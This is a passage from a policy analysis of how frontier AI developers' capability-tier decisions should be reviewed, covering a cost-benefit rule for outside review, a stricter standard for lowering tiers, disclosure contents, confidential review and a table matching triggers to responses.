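These results are good evidence that experts wanted outside verification, but they don't settle who should make the final decision. Participants could support several verifiers, and verifying a threshold is different from deciding whether to release a model. The survey also defined capability thresholds to include adequate safeguards, whereas a tier depends on ability alone. Finally, the survey predates every reclassification discussed here, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

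### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the developer's tier is too low, c the chance that a review would catch the mistake, L the loss that catching it would avoid, and D the cost of the review and any delay. A review is worth its cost when:

p × c × L > D

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 50%, L is $2 billion and D is $20 million. Then p must exceed $20 million ÷ (0.5 × $2 billion), which is 2%.

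L is an average, because an underrated model may never harm anyone. If a wrong tier would lead to a $200 billion catastrophe in 1% of cases, L is $2 billion.

The other numbers depend on how the review works. An evaluator with four days and limited access might have only a 10% chance of catching a mistake, and p would then have to exceed 10% to justify the review. Delay can matter even more. If holding back a product costs $10 million a day, a 30-day review costs at least $300 million and is worthwhile only if p exceeds 30%. A review that runs while customers use the model under strict safeguards may cost far less.

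The rule also helps to decide whether to check every model or only those with a warning sign. Suppose 1% of tiers are too low, and a warning sign appears for 60% of the models with a wrong tier and 10% of those with a correct one. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 tier decisions, with the same c, L and D as before.

| | Review every decision | Review only after a warning |
|---|---|---|
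| Number of reviews | 1,000 | 105 |
| Cost | $20 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Mistakes caught | 5 | 3 |
| Loss avoided | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Net result | $10 billion worse off | $3.9 billion better off |

After a warning, the chance that the tier is wrong rises from 1% to about 5.7% (6 of 105), well above the 2% at which review becomes worthwhile. But if more than about 4.4% of all tiers were wrong, even models without a warning would be worth reviewing. The dispute between supporters of triggers and supporters of universal testing therefore depends heavily on how often developers are wrong and how many of their mistakes produce a warning.

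Nobody knows how often developers are wrong, and the lack of announced corrections is only weak evidence that they rarely are. Even if reviews caught every mistake, finding out would take a long time. If 20 randomly chosen reviews found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 2% would take 149 such reviews, all finding no mistakes.

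The rule is also hard to apply to extreme losses. If L is $200 billion instead of $2 billion, a review is worth its cost once p exceeds 0.02%. No evidence about AI models is good enough to distinguish 0.01% from 0.03%, so the rule would justify reviewing everything and taking almost any other precaution, however expensive. There is also no agreed value of L for a disaster that could kill millions of people or end human control over AI.

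A company would also reach a different answer from society's, because other people would bear most of the loss. If the company expected to pay only 5% of it, the company would count L as $100 million, and a review would seem worthwhile only when p exceeded 40%. Liability can narrow this gap, which is one reason to keep it. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so liability can't replace a duty to seek review.

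### A stricter test for relaxing than for tightening

A missing safeguard can do far more harm than an unnecessary one, which supports an asymmetric standard. A developer could raise a model's tier at once on its own evidence, but would need outside evidence to lower a tier, to conclude after a warning sign that a model has not crossed a threshold, or to loosen a threshold's wording.

The standard would not have delayed OpenAI's first restrictions on Astra in August 2026 or the safeguards Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It would have affected three other decisions.

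Under this standard, Anthropic would have needed an outside reviewer to apply the old and new wording to the same evidence when it reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The standard would have to cover any rewording that could move a model from above a threshold to below it, even if the company called the change a clarification. Otherwise, companies could use that label to avoid review.

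Under the asymmetric standard, OpenAI would have needed outside evidence to keep GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical after the Hugging Face break-in. The best such evidence, from AISI's hardened-network test, came only in December. It supported OpenAI's decision, so imposing Critical safeguards in the meantime would have burdened users for months with little benefit. This is the strongest objection to the standard, but a faster, narrower test in August would have avoided most of that burden.

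The standard would also have required outside evidence for Anthropic's August decision on automated research, but METR's review did not settle the question. The standard therefore needs an "unresolved" category. Developers could keep the stricter safeguards on a model in that category until better evidence arrived, much as they already do with precautionary classifications.

A standard can also require outside evidence without requiring outside permission. In a mild version, a developer could proceed against an evaluator's advice if it first published the evaluator's conclusion and its own reply. In a stricter version, a regulator would decide whether the developer could proceed. The mild version adds little protection against a company willing to accept bad publicity, but it needs no new agency and would expose disagreements that now stay private.

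### Incentives, emergencies and released models

A developer has a reason to avoid warnings that lead to expensive reviews. It could set its warning levels high, choose easier tests or not record an awkward result. Schuett and colleagues found strong agreement that companies may downplay risks to stay below thresholds (1.44).

If a review costs $20 million and there is a 10% chance that someone will discover a hidden warning, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $200 million to offset this incentive. The state laws' maximum of $1 million for a first violation is far too low, but a fine under the EU's AI Act could be high enough.

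Some triggers should also be events the developer does not control, such as fixed dates, incidents and findings by independent researchers. Randomly chosen reviews would help too, because a developer could not avoid them by finding nothing in its own tests. They would also provide the missing information about how often tiers are wrong.

A developer may hesitate to raise a model's tier if it fears that it can never lower it again. It should therefore be able to request a review and get an answer by a fixed date. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, a missed deadline works in the developer's favour. The asymmetric standard would instead keep the stricter safeguards in place. To prevent endless delay, the developer could then turn to a second accredited evaluator that it did not choose itself.

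In an emergency, the developer should restrict the model before explaining why. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order this if the developer refused. Such an order should expire unless outside evidence supports it, because governments can also overreact, as the US government may have done with Claude Fable 5.

An emergency may instead call for wider access, for example when attackers are exploiting a software flaw that only a restricted model can help repair quickly. The developer could give vetted defenders temporary access without changing the model's tier, report the exception within days and let an outsider review it afterwards.

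Some of the bills would do little about models that become more dangerous after release. The American AI Security Act covers a model's first release and later versions with substantial modifications, so a powerful new tool added by a customer might not lead to a review. A standard based on warning signs would cover that case if someone reported the result. During the review, the developer could restrict the relevant tools or the length of tasks and leave the rest of the product available.

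### What a published decision should contain

Readers can check a tier decision only if they know what the developer tested, how it ran the tests and why the results led to that tier. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that initially covers chemical and biological benchmarks, asks developers to explain much of this, including how the results informed their decisions. A tier decision also depends on judgement and on the wording of a threshold, so readers need some further information to check it.

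| Item | What the developer should publish | Why it matters in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier for the saved version it tested, and any differences from the released one | OpenAI continued some work on Astra between its first warning and its Critical determination |
| Elicitation | Tools, harness, computing budget, and whether it removed refusals | Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another |
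| Results | All planned tests, the number of runs, and warning levels set beforehand | OpenAI reported Astra's scores on two retired biology tests as well as the new ones |
| Uncertainty | A range, the standard of proof, and the main reasons the conclusion could be wrong | Anthropic reported "less than a factor of 2" when its private figures implied 1.97 |
| Dissent | Significant objections from staff and outsiders, with replies | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can disagree with the chief executive but cannot block a release |
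| Redactions | The kind of evidence removed, the reason, and whether the conclusion depends on it | METR listed which important evidence about Anthropic it could not discuss |
| Change log | Dated changes to tiers, thresholds, tests and safeguards | Anthropic dropped its compute trigger without announcing it |

Existing system cards contain some of this information. Astra's covers results better than uncertainty, and it came too late for outside criticism to affect the release. A developer could publish within days a decision to raise a tier and add the evidence later. It should publish a decision to lower a tier before relaxing any safeguards.

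Staff may be reluctant to record dissent if their names will become public. The developer could publish a summary of each objection without naming who raised it, and let a confidential reviewer confirm that the summary is fair.

More detailed reports can still mislead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi values the companies' voluntary risk reports because they often reveal embarrassing or alarming facts, but doubts anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law alongside its main policy. A legal duty might also make companies write more cautiously. Someone with access to the underlying records should therefore check whether the published account is accurate and complete.

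### Secrets and confidential review

Some details should stay private, such as working attack code, instructions for dangerous experiments and methods that speed up AI research. According to Hot Air, Amodei's proposal would require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly but let them give key sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.

That division is sensible if the reviewer sees everything relevant to the tier and can publish an independent conclusion. The public should at least learn whether the reviewer agrees, how confident they are, and whether the missing evidence would change a reader's view. Confidential review gives the public little more than the developer's word if the developer can edit the conclusion.

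Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. A developer can describe a software flaw once its owner has repaired it, but a recipe for a weapon may remain dangerous indefinitely. Trade secrets usually lose value as competitors catch up. Redactions for flaws and trade secrets should therefore have review dates, while a reviewer with suitable clearance could check the permanently sensitive material. None of these reasons justifies hiding the tier, the date of the decision or the existence of a disagreement.

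### Matching triggers to responses

Asterisks in the table below mark entries that already appear, in the same or similar form, in a law, a code of practice, a company policy or a pending proposal. The other entries apply the asymmetric standard or fill gaps it leaves.

| Trigger | Internal reassessment | Disclosure | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Full assessment before release* | Public report at release* | Tests before release* |
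| Small update | Comparison with the last fully tested version | Entry in the change log | None |
| Material gain from training, tools or computing power | Full reassessment* | Updated report to the regulator*, result to the public | Tests before the change goes live* |
| Outsiders find an ability the developer missed | Reassessment with the same methods | Result and any change of tier | Required to rule the threshold out |
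| Serious incident or near miss | Reassessment* | Incident report to the authorities* | Required to rule the threshold out, if the incident suggests greater ability |
| Safeguard failure that reveals no new ability | Safeguards only | Notice once the developer has fixed it | Test of the repaired safeguard |
| Developer raises a tier | Stricter safeguards at once | Decision within days, evidence later | Afterwards, without delaying the safeguards |
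| Developer wants to lower a tier | Full reassessment | Decision and evidence before safeguards change | Required first |
| Developer wants to loosen a threshold's wording | Old and new wording applied to the same evidence | Marked comparison and justification* | Required first |
| Report omits key evidence | Check that each redaction is still necessary | List of redactions and reasons | Confidential review of the full report* |
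| Six months without another trigger | Tests with current tools and methods* | Date and result | Random sample of decisions |
| Imminent catastrophic danger | Restrict the model first | Immediate notice to the government* | Review after the restriction; government may order suspension* |
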